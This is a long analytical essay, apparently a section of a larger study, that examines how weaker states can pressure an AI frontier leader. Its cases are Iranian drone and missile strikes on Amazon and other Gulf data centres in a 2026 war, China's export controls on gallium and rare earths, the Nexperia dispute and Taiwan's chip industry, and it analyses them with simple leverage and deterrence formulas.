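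News accounts disagree about when Iran first hit a data centre. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) dates the first attack to 30 April, while Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts it before dawn on 1 March. The best evidence is the status page of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which puts the impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. Customers reported outages on 1 March, so the first strike came that afternoon, one day into the war. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS posted its last public update on the Bahrain outage on 30 April, which probably explains CNN's date.

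The table lists the strikes on data centres, including some that rest only on Iran's word.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two Amazon sites in the UAE | Drones hit both directly, as Amazon confirmed on 2 March |
| 1–2 March | Amazon site in Bahrain | A drone exploded nearby and damaged it |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran | A missile destroyed the building |
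| About 23 March | Amazon's Bahrain region | Drone activity disrupted services again |
| About 1 April | Amazon site in Bahrain | Iran struck it a day after threatening American technology companies |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre in Dubai | Iran claimed a hit |
| 18 and 21 July | Amazon site at Askar, Bahrain | Iran struck it twice |
| 24 July | Amazon site at Zallaq, Bahrain | Iran struck it |

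The Jerusalem Post reported the strike on Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of much of Iran's military, but did not name the attacker. Iranian media blamed the United States and Israel. The site hit was probably the Iranian data centre that CNN said American forces attacked. According to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran*, the bank was processing military salaries at the time.

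Iran's Tasnim news agency then published a list of possible targets, as Free Malaysia Today's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* (2026) reported on 12 March. CNN attributes the list to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that runs Iran's missiles, and counts 29 sites on it, including some owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

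ICT Business cites ACLED, a non-profit that records armed conflicts, for the July dates. European satellite images confirm damage at both Bahrain sites but don't show how severe it was, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised in Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026).

A ceasefire began on 8 April, but peace talks failed within days and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A deal signed on 17 June lifted the American blockade and Iran's restrictions on the strait, but it held for only three weeks. After Iran attacked commercial ships in July, American forces hit more than 300 targets in three nights, according to *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026) by CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East. The American blockade resumed on 14 July.

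Another truce followed in August, but according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026), diplomacy since February had brought only pauses. MacCammon (2026) wrote in *The Iran peace deal expires* that the June agreement had lapsed by 20 August. In the autumn Iran's Houthi allies opened an offensive in Yemen and attacked Saudi Arabia. As of early December, the war has killed thousands of people and still has no settlement. The Strait of Hormuz and Iran's ports remain largely blocked.

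### What the strikes did to American computing

Amazon first expected to reconnect the damaged UAE zone within several hours. On 2 March it raised its estimate to at least a day and then warned that recovery would be "prolonged", as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) reported. The strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires had caused further damage. Two of the UAE's three availability zones (groups of data centres meant to fail separately) were badly impaired. Banking, payment and food delivery services that relied on them stopped or faltered.

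The sites in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that AWS was by then telling customers to move their data to other parts of the world and giving no date for reopening. In March it had advised them to restore their systems from backups kept elsewhere. Cloud companies copy data between zones so that losing one does no lasting harm, but this protects customers much less when two of three zones fail together. Customers with no copy outside the region risked losing their data for good.

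The attacks did little to slow American AI. Amazon lost cloud capacity in the region, but American companies train most of their strongest models in the United States, which Iran's missiles could not reach. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran would need until 2035 to build a missile with enough range. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but hasn't disclosed whether the strikes affected it. In terms of the earlier damage estimate, the outage lasted many months but did very little harm per month to the United States as a whole.

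### Cheap weapons and expensive targets

Analysts usually estimate that a Shahed, the type of Iranian drone used on 1 March, costs $20,000 to $50,000. The price of a new AI campus gives a rough idea of what such a drone can destroy. TechSpot puts the planned Stargate UAE site in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $30 million per megawatt. If the defences shot down 19 of every 20 drones, and each drone cost $50,000, Iran would spend $1 million on drones per hit. If each hit destroyed one megawatt of equipment, the damage would be 30 times the cost of the drones. The ratio was probably lower for Amazon's sites, since ordinary cloud servers cost much less than the newest AI chips.

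The weapons were only a small part of what retaliation cost Iran, however. One analyst estimated in April that the American blockade would cost Iran $435 million a day in lost trade. The two blockades had lasted about 210 days by 5 December, so the total would be about $91 billion if the estimate was right and the daily loss stayed the same. The Pentagon put its own spending on the war at $48.3 billion as of November, and the American economy is more than 50 times the size of Iran's.

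Closing the Strait of Hormuz hurt the leader more than the strikes on data centres did. The International Energy Agency called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Prices rose around the world, and in November the Republicans lost control of Congress, a defeat that many observers blamed partly on the war. Iran could close the strait without matching the US Navy because commercial ships stay away from places where they might be hit.

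### The attack Iran failed to prevent

Iran's threat to retaliate was highly credible, since it had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024 and in June 2025. Because w was already close to one, the inequality G > w × D means Washington and Jerusalem must have expected the damage to be smaller than the gain. The June 2025 war, which ended after 12 days, may have encouraged them to think so.

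Much of Iran's retaliation worked as a second strike should. Iran had a decentralised war plan, so its forces kept firing after its leaders were killed. By 28 March, American forces had hit more than 11,000 targets, yet a leaked US intelligence report concluded in early April that Iran still had 70 per cent of its missiles and launchers. Responsible Statecraft cites reports that the Americans used Claude to help assess intelligence and identify targets.

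This is some evidence that current AI doesn't make hidden missiles easy to destroy, even for an attacker that controls the sky. It is weaker evidence about a nuclear first strike, because American forces were also attacking many other targets and didn't need to destroy all the missiles at once. Missiles that survived in blocked tunnels may also have been unusable.

Iran's deterrent failed because its enemies thought they could bear the punishment. They may have underestimated it, but punishment they didn't foresee couldn't have deterred them. Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) describes how a war begun to weaken Iran's missile and nuclear programmes became an open-ended fight over the Strait of Hormuz.

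### Escalation during the war

Threats against technology companies did little to restrain the bombing. In a statement reported by China Daily (2026), the IRGC said it had struck Amazon's Bahrain site because the United States and Israel had ignored its warning. It promised harsher punishment if the bombing continued, but the bombing continued.

Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz may have had more effect. On 30 March President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and oil wells, and possibly its desalination plants, unless it made a deal and reopened the strait. Eight days later he accepted a ceasefire that included reopening it, without having carried out most of the threat. Fear of even higher oil prices is a plausible reason, but Iran was also under heavy pressure to agree, and nobody outside the two governments can say which side the threats influenced more.

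Iran's attacks on its neighbours partly backfired. It hit the Gulf states on the first day, before any of them had attacked it, so they had little to lose by joining in. In the terms used earlier, v was already high for them, and only the difference between w and v deters. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain all later attacked Iran. But Iran's attacks also strained their ties to Washington. The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026) reported that they had lost faith in American protection by late June, and described this as an advantage for Iran.

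### Later attacks

The June agreement is the best evidence that retaliation gained Iran anything. Iran promised to dilute its highly enriched uranium. In return, the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell oil freely at once, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called a "major concession from Washington". Iran had already been selling oil under sanctions, so part of this improved on its prewar position.

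The agreement did not protect Iran for long. Iran attacked ships again in July, and American bombing resumed partly as a result. Iran described the July strikes on Amazon as retaliation for an American attack on its unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, and accused the company of serving American military intelligence.

Those strikes didn't visibly stop the American bombing. CENTCOM's *U.S. Concludes 13th Night of Strikes on Iranian Military Targets* (2026) reported that it continued for a 13th consecutive night on 23 July, after the two attacks on the Askar site. The Americans paused soon after the attack on Zallaq, but ABC News' *Airstrikes have paused and talks are pressing forward* (2026) linked the pause to negotiations. When Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces on 28 July, the defenders intercepted them all, and the United States hit dozens more targets the next day,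 according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Strikes IRGC Targets After Attempted Iranian Attacks* (2026).

The cost of the war may make a future president slower to attack Iran, or it may persuade them that Iran is too dangerous to leave alone while it can close the strait. Nothing so far shows which is more likely.

### Investment in exposed places

Iran's strikes seem to have deterred companies more than governments. The UAE had hoped to become a world centre for AI, and OpenAI planned to take a fifth of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. More than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had still not signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients are reconsidering projects and some insurers won't take on certain risks. Data centre insurance has become much more expensive and is sometimes unavailable.

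A company is easier to deter than a government because it can usually build elsewhere and lose only the advantage of the first site. Suppose cheap energy would save the owner of a $1 billion data centre in the Gulf $40 million a year. If the owner sees a 5 per cent chance each year of an uninsured strike that destroys it, the expected loss is $50 million a year, which is more than the saving, so building there is no longer worthwhile. The same risk would hardly matter to a government that thought its security was at stake.

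The war may not be the only reason for the delays, since large data centre projects often stall over financing, electricity or export permits. Gulf governments also remain rich and committed to AI. Their alignment with Washington helped make the sites targets. Responsible Statecraft notes that the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to phase out equipment from China's Huawei to get American chips. G42 was later one of only two non-American companies on an Iranian target list.

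### Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers

Ukraine had already shown that a state without nuclear weapons could inflict serious military losses deep inside a nuclear power. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks smuggled into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and about ten destroyed. Even at an illustrative price of $10,000 each, the drones would have cost only about $1.2 million, although the operation took 18 months to prepare.

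Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on military sites whose loss would undermine its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, but Moscow replied with conventional missiles and drones. The raid left Russia's land-based missiles and submarines untouched, so Russia kept its second-strike capability. A similar attack on a state with a few dozen warheads could look much more like the start of a disarming strike.

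The raid didn't stop Russia from bombing Ukraine, so it is not an example of successful deterrence. It was closer to denial, because it hit aircraft that were firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. But it does show that a weaker state can reach targets far beyond the range of its missiles. Iran, or any other state with capable agents, might in principle attack data centres in the United States this way, though it would have to expect much harsher retaliation than for a strike in Bahrain.

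### How the leader can protect its data centres

Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that data centres are giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that owners can do little to harden them against bombs and drones. Air defences can protect them but, as with missile defence, have to be nearly perfect. A system that stops 95 per cent of drones would probably let through at least one in an attack by 20. Many interceptors also cost far more than the drones they destroy.

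The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted* (2026) reports that the head of one defence technology company advises civilian firms to coordinate with the military for protection. Such coordination could also strengthen an enemy's case for treating the firms' buildings as military targets. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that one data centre may serve both military and commercial customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

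Dispersal works well for ordinary cloud services. If a company needs one gigawatt of computing and puts it all on one site, a single successful attack could stop everything. If it builds 12 sites of 100 megawatts each, an enemy could destroy two without reducing the supply below what the company needs. But the company must then guard 12 sites and buy a fifth more equipment. Dispersal works less well for training large models, because the chips must constantly exchange results and long distances slow them down.

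The simplest form of dispersal is to build outside the enemy's range. That protects the leader but not partners such as the UAE, which cannot move. It also weakens Iran's position over time, because the more investment Iran scares away from the Gulf, the fewer American targets it can threaten there.

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Rock and concrete could protect the chips from most drones and many missiles. But a one-gigawatt site would still need power lines and transformers, and would have to release nearly a gigawatt of heat at the surface. An attacker could shut it down by hitting the power or cooling equipment. If the owner kept spare transformers and cooling units nearby, though, the outage would be shorter than if the chips had to be replaced.

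## Cutting off chips and critical minerals

Iran did its greatest damage in the 2026 war by closing a strait that oil tankers could not easily avoid. A government whose companies make nearly all of the world's supply of a material can do much the same by refusing export licences, which leaves foreign factories short. China has done this to the United States repeatedly since 2023, so there is more evidence about this tactic than about nuclear retaliation or the sabotage of AI projects.

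### What makes a supply a chokepoint

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks of finance, communication and production tend to centralise, because newcomers connect where most others already are and companies save money by sending business through a few large intermediaries, or hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also cut others off from the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the idea as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

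To cut a rival off from a hub, a state needs the hub on its territory and laws that let it give orders to the people who run the hub. In 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT, the Belgian service through which banks send each other payment messages, to disconnect Iranian banks. By contrast, the United States could read much of the world's internet traffic but had no institutions for ordering companies to cut a country off. China acquired its main legal tool in December 2020, when its Export Control Law took effect (Wachtmeister 2025, *China's mineral export restrictions*).

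Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell, so their theory covers chips better than minerals. Minerals fit the older idea that a country is vulnerable if it buys a good from one state and has no other supplier. Ore seldom creates this vulnerability because many countries have deposits. According to *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026), China was the largest producer of 39 of the 77 mineral commodities that the US Geological Survey tracks, but had a much smaller share of world reserves. China's strength is in refining, so other countries can end their dependence if they have time to build refineries.

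### Tracing an AI chip back through its suppliers

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips but does not manufacture them. Its engineers use specialised design software, a market that three companies dominate. TSMC in Taiwan then prints the designs onto silicon wafers and joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. To print the finest features, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The machines project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and Japanese firms make most EUV photoresist.

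The table gives rounded market shares, mostly for 2025. The rare earth and germanium figures come from Wachtmeister, and the gallium figure comes from Schnebele (2026), *Gallium*, a USGS summary of the world market.

| Supply | Main supplier | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three firms, all subject to US controls | about 75% |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% |
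| Most advanced processors | Taiwan | about 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | about 80% |
| EUV photoresist | Japan | about 90% |
| Refined rare earths | China | 91% |
| Rare-earth magnets | China | 93% |
| Refined germanium | China | 92% |
| Primary gallium | China | 99% |

China's supplies have the least direct role in the AI processor itself, which is mostly silicon. Gallium compounds go into power converters and the lasers that link servers, germanium into optical fibre, and rare-earth magnets into the motors of chipmaking machines. Without these materials, companies would struggle to build data centres and chip factories, but TSMC could probably keep making processors for some time.

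The governments that could stop the supply of AI chips much faster are American partners. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Washington also has legal authority over ASML's machines because they contain American parts. So far the Dutch and Japanese have used their positions to help the leader, joining the American restrictions on chipmaking equipment in March 2023. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that some senators want to compel them to match every American restriction on Chinese chipmakers. An ally that quarrelled badly with Washington might be slow to cooperate, but cutting off TSMC's or Nvidia's supplies would put its defence at risk.

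### What a gallium cut-off would cost

The earlier formula for temporary damage multiplied the monthly loss by the months until recovery. A trade cut-off also hurts the state that imposes it, so a simple measure of leverage is

leverage = (a − b) × T

where a is the target's monthly loss, b the monthly loss of the state that cuts off the supply, and T the number of months the target needs to replace it. Subtracting b shows roughly who would tire first. Strictly, b does not make the leader's loss any smaller. It gives the leader a reason to doubt that the weaker actor will go through with the threat, or keep it up.

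Gallium is a metal that refiners extract in tiny amounts while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987, and the roughly 19,000 kilograms it used in 2025 all came ultimately from imports. Nearly three-quarters went into integrated circuits, including those in high-performance computers.

*Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (USGS, 2024) estimates that a complete Chinese cut-off of gallium would reduce American GDP by $3.1 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion. Its model first calculates how far supply would fall and prices would rise. It then assumes that industries stay as close as possible to their old pattern of production with less gallium, and traces the losses through the rest of the economy. If the $3.1 billion is the loss over a year, *a* is about $258 million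 per month.

For b, Schnebele puts American imports in 2025 at $15 million of gallium metal and $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers. Even if China had sold all of it, a cut-off would have cost Chinese firms only about $11 million a month. T is the least certain figure. If we assume three years,

(258 − 11) × 36 ≈ $8.9 billion

The model's highest estimate would raise the result to about $24 billion. China could make this threat cheaply, since the United States would lose about $23 for each dollar China lost. But even the higher figure is small for the United States, at half of what the Pentagon says it has spent on the Iran war. A president who expected a lead in AI to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars would not give it up to avoid that loss.

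GDP is a poor measure of the military harm, however. Schnebele reports that gallium-based circuits have no effective substitute in many defence applications, so a small shortage could delay weapons that matter far more than their price suggests. The United Nations University cites a 2023 report that the Pentagon held a reserve of germanium but none of gallium. Companies' stocks at the end of 2025 would have lasted about nine weeks. Metal Tech News (2024) reports that chipmakers would bear about 40 per cent of the estimated loss from a joint cut-off of gallium and germanium.

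China tested the threat when it banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025, but American consumption didn't fall. US imports of the metal rose from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, and their average price rose by about 30 per cent. Mining Journal's *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole* had reported a USGS finding that a total ban could raise prices by more than 150 per cent. In Europe, prices rose by 365 per cent, according to Wachtmeister.

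It isn't clear where the American imports came from. China exported almost no raw gallium in 2025, and Japan and Russia, the only other primary producers, made about 9,000 kilograms between them. Much of the rest must have come from foreign stocks, recycled scrap, or Chinese metal that traders moved through other countries. The ban might have hurt more in its second or third year, as stocks ran out.

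### The cut-off of Japan in 2010

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands both countries claim. Shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan then slowed or stopped for about two months. Japan released the captain on 24 September, days after the first reports of a cut-off.

The episode is weaker evidence that cutting off minerals works than many people took it to be. Japanese companies could not have run short within days. China had also suspended high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, either of which may have mattered more. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later pointed out that shipments did not fall at every Japanese port, and that China had already cut its export quotas for all countries that summer.

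The longer-term effects are clearer. Japan built up stocks of rare earths, and its manufacturers learned to use less of the scarcest ones. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade. This was a loss for China, but even with a rich economy, a strong motive and ten years to adapt, Japan still bought most of its supply from China.

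China could also discourage competitors without an embargo. Rare earth prices soared in 2011 and then collapsed, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Private investors remember that, which is one reason new refineries need government support.

### China's controls from 2023 to 2025

The current series of restrictions began in October 2022, when the United States barred sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, in order to slow Chinese military and AI development. The table follows Wachtmeister's chronology and adds the American affiliates rule of September 2025.

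| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| August 2023 | | Licences for gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Licences for graphite, announced three days later |
| September 2024 | | Licences for antimony |
| December 2024 | More controls on chipmaking | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, the next day |
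| April 2025 | Tariffs on Chinese goods rise to 145% | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| May 2025 | Ban on chip-design software | |
| September 2025 | Export blacklist extended to companies' affiliates | |
| October 2025 | Threat of a further 100% tariff | Five more rare earths, and foreign goods containing Chinese material |

China's early controls on gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony did not stop Washington from tightening its chip restrictions in October 2023, soon after the gallium licences took effect, and again in December 2024. Wachtmeister thinks China meant the mineral controls to deter further containment of its technology. If so, they failed, although we can't know whether Washington would otherwise have gone further.

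The rare-earth controls of April 2025 had a much quicker effect. Carmakers need small amounts of dysprosium and terbium to keep the magnets in electric motors working when they get hot, and many had only weeks of stock. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it lacked magnets. A shortage that stops car production within two months puts far more pressure on a government than a slightly larger bill for radio chips, even if nobody can quickly estimate either cost.

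In October, China went further and claimed authority over goods made abroad that contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The United States has long applied a similar rule to foreign chips made with American technology. China was now trying to control production in other countries in addition to its own direct sales, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts for a state with a strong position in a network.

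### What each side conceded

Trump and Xi agreed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and buy American soybeans. The United States would cut its tariffs by ten percentage points and suspend port fees on Chinese ships. It would also suspend the affiliates rule for a year. That rule had extended the US export blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed one.

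The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that China's commerce ministry issued only a general statement, so most of these details come from the American side. The White House described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023. Later events suggest that this description overstated the change.

The White House listed no loosening of AI chip controls, but Washington eased several chip-related measures in 2025. The evidence that mineral restrictions caused this easing varies in strength.

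| American measure | Imposed | Eased | Link to minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip-design software | 29 May 2025 | 3 July 2025 | Strong: lifted six days after a deal on faster rare-earth licences |
| Ban on Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | July 2025 | Strong: the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied it to the deal on magnets |
| Affiliates rule | September 2025 | Suspended from 10 November 2025 | Strong: part of the same truce as the October controls |
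| Ban on Nvidia's H200 chip | When the chip came out | December 2025 | Unclear: Nvidia had lobbied hard, and Washington took a quarter of the revenue |
| Ban on the most advanced AI chips | October 2022 | Still in force | None |

The US restrictions whose easing was strongly linked to minerals were all recent. Washington had imposed the H20 and software bans after China's April controls, so easing them mostly restored the earlier position. The affiliates rule was a month old when Trump agreed to suspend it. Rare earths therefore helped China reverse new restrictions, but not the core of the chip controls. The decision to allow H200 sales may be an exception, because the chip was much more powerful than anything Nvidia could previously sell in China, but Nvidia's lobbying alone could explain that decision.

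The threat of a cutoff may also have stopped some restrictions before they were announced. In November 2026 Trump was asked about delays in restricting exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, he suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. Trump was guessing at a subordinate's motives, but successful deterrence would produce this kind of hesitation.

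### What is in force in December 2026

*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to extend the truce by two months while they explored a larger deal. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) confirmed on 9 November that China had since extended its own suspensions, so the October 2025 controls remain suspended until 10 January 2027.

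That suspension never covered the April 2025 controls. Exporters still need case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

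The American ban on the most advanced chips continues. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the administration closed a loophole that had let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. Data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies from China and certain other states, and sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. The administration issued the rule despite the prospect of renewed mineral controls.

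AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says Beijing has learned to keep its promises in steps, and analysts think holding back some shipments gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher. But a leader that suffers shortages even while it keeps the truce has less to lose by breaking it.

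### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker based in Nijmegen, has been Chinese-owned since 2017. It makes simple, cheap components such as diodes and transistors, and a single car uses hundreds of them. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American affiliates rule appeared, the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions because it feared the Chinese owner would move its technology out of Europe. A court then suspended the chief executive. On 4 October, China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips.

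Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda cut production in North America, and German manufacturers warned of stoppages. A diode may cost a few cents, but a manufacturer can't finish a car without it and has to test another supplier's part before using it. In the leverage formula, the chips had a large a and a T of several months, despite their trivial price.

The Busan deal committed China to letting the exports resume, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. China therefore got most of what it wanted from a country with the world's only maker of EUV machines. The Dutch could have retaliated by no longer servicing Chinese lithography equipment, but that would have extended a dispute over car parts to ASML's largest markets. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese managers were still fighting over the company in 2026, giving carmakers a good reason to look for other suppliers.

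### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

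These controls are a much weaker threat against the United States than the control of rare earths. American companies make the strongest models, so a customer who lost access to a Chinese one could replace it within days, and T would be close to zero. Because of the exemption, China also could not take back the open models that foreign companies have already downloaded. The controls could hurt some American firms that build products on cheap Chinese models, and poorer countries that rely on those models, but they look better suited to keeping Chinese technology from leaking abroad.

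### How using the lever weakens it

A cut-off gives every buyer a reason to find another supplier. Since 2023 companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the Pentagon has given $29.9 million to a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Countries outside China already have the capacity to produce about 120,000 kilograms a year, six times what the United States uses, though most of that capacity is idle. Reopening an old plant could take much less time than building a new one, but its owner would need some protection against a return of cheap Chinese metal.

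Chinese rare earths will take longer to replace. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company planned to open its large new magnet plant in 2028. If that plant and others succeed, China's best lever will be much weaker by the end of the decade. But the USGS still counts China as a major source of 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports, so Beijing could restrict others instead.

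If a weaker actor never cuts off supplies, the leader may doubt that it would, but frequent cut-offs push the leader to develop other sources. The best compromise may be a cut-off long enough to alarm the leader but too short to make new refineries profitable. China's pattern of imposing controls and then suspending them for two months or a year at a time fits this description, though it may not have been planned that way.

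The leader can also retaliate with its own chokepoints, which raises b. Suppose China costs the United States $250 million a month by withholding gallium, and Washington responds by withholding software worth $500 million a month to China. China then loses $250 million a month more than the United States does and has a strong reason to settle. The software ban of May 2025 probably had some of this effect.

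But the leader's chokepoints also weaken with use. Chinese companies have spent heavily on their own chips and design software since 2022 because they can't count on American ones. A restriction already in place also no longer works as a threat. After four years of chip controls, Washington has fewer new ones to threaten, unless it is willing to lift some and make their return depend on China's behaviour.

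### Does Taiwan's chip industry deter an attack?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. He argued that Taiwan's chip factories protect it because China needs their products and the United States needs them enough to defend Taiwan. Here the weaker state, Taiwan, is deterring China, which trails the United States in AI, but the shield depends partly on how the United States would respond.

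In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost China about 17 per cent of its GDP in the first year, against about 7 per cent for the United States. These losses support the idea that Taiwan's chip industry deters an attack. But much of China's loss would come from the collapse of its trade rather than from missing chips, so attacking Taiwan would be costly even if the island had no chip industry.

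An army that seized TSMC's plants would soon be unable to make advanced chips in them, because they need Dutch machines and spare parts, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of experienced engineers. Some people's fear that the factories invite an invasion because China would like to own them is therefore the weaker worry.

A stronger argument is that China might gain by stopping the factories. Washington doesn't let Chinese companies buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes, while American AI companies depend on them. The more tightly the United States enforces its controls, the less China would lose from a halt in production, and the more the halt would slow American AI development. A blockade of Taiwan would then do roughly what missiles on data centres are meant to do in MAIM, on a much larger scale. It would also risk a war with the United States, so it would make sense only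 if Beijing was already close to wanting that war or thought the AI gap was about to become irreversible.

The military analysts Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chip factories if China invaded. That would be deterrence by punishment, but the threat would be hard to believe. Taiwan would be wrecking the basis of its economy after the invasion had begun, and China might lose less than Taiwan's friends would.

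TSMC is building factories in Arizona, where it has promised to invest $165 billion. As they expand, the United States will have less to lose if Taiwan's production stops, and so perhaps less reason to fight for the island. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, and the United States has other reasons to care about Taiwan's defence. Chips probably affect when a war might happen and how damaging it would be more than whether China wants one. At their November meeting, Xi pressed Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks China has already gained room to manoeuvre on Taiwan. Beijing may gain more by using minerals to press the United States over its Taiwan policy than from any plan involving the factories.

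### Can AI shorten the time to substitute?

AI can reduce T by searching for magnet alloys that need no rare earths, predicting where ore lies, and helping engineers tune a refinery. Help with refining may matter most in the short run, because separating rare earths takes hundreds of repeated chemical steps and much of China's advantage is practical experience. In December 2023 China banned the export of technology for making rare-earth magnets, adding to its existing ban on separation technology. A capable model could help engineers elsewhere rediscover some of that knowledge.

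But developing a substitute is only part of the work. Suppose development takes 12 months, testing and certification take 12, and building a plant takes 24. If AI made development ten times faster and halved the testing time, the total would fall from 48 months to about 31. A leader that started only when the cut-off began would still face more than two and a half years of shortage. Even if development and testing were instant, the total would be 24 months unless construction also became faster.

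AI can also raise a. The leader needs more magnets, power electronics and optical parts as it builds more data centres, robots and drones. And if it believes that a few months' lead could decide the contest, it will count each month of delay as a larger loss. A weaker actor's threat to cut off minerals could therefore grow stronger for some years while the leader builds its refineries, then lose most of its force when they open.

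## Whether the leader will believe the threat

A government that withholds minerals loses some export sales, but one that fires nuclear weapons at a stronger state must expect that state to destroy what is left of it. Retaliation also can't restore what a first strike has destroyed. A frontier leader that expects the weaker actor to reason this way may put w, the chance that the weaker actor orders retaliation, close to zero, however many warheads could still get through.

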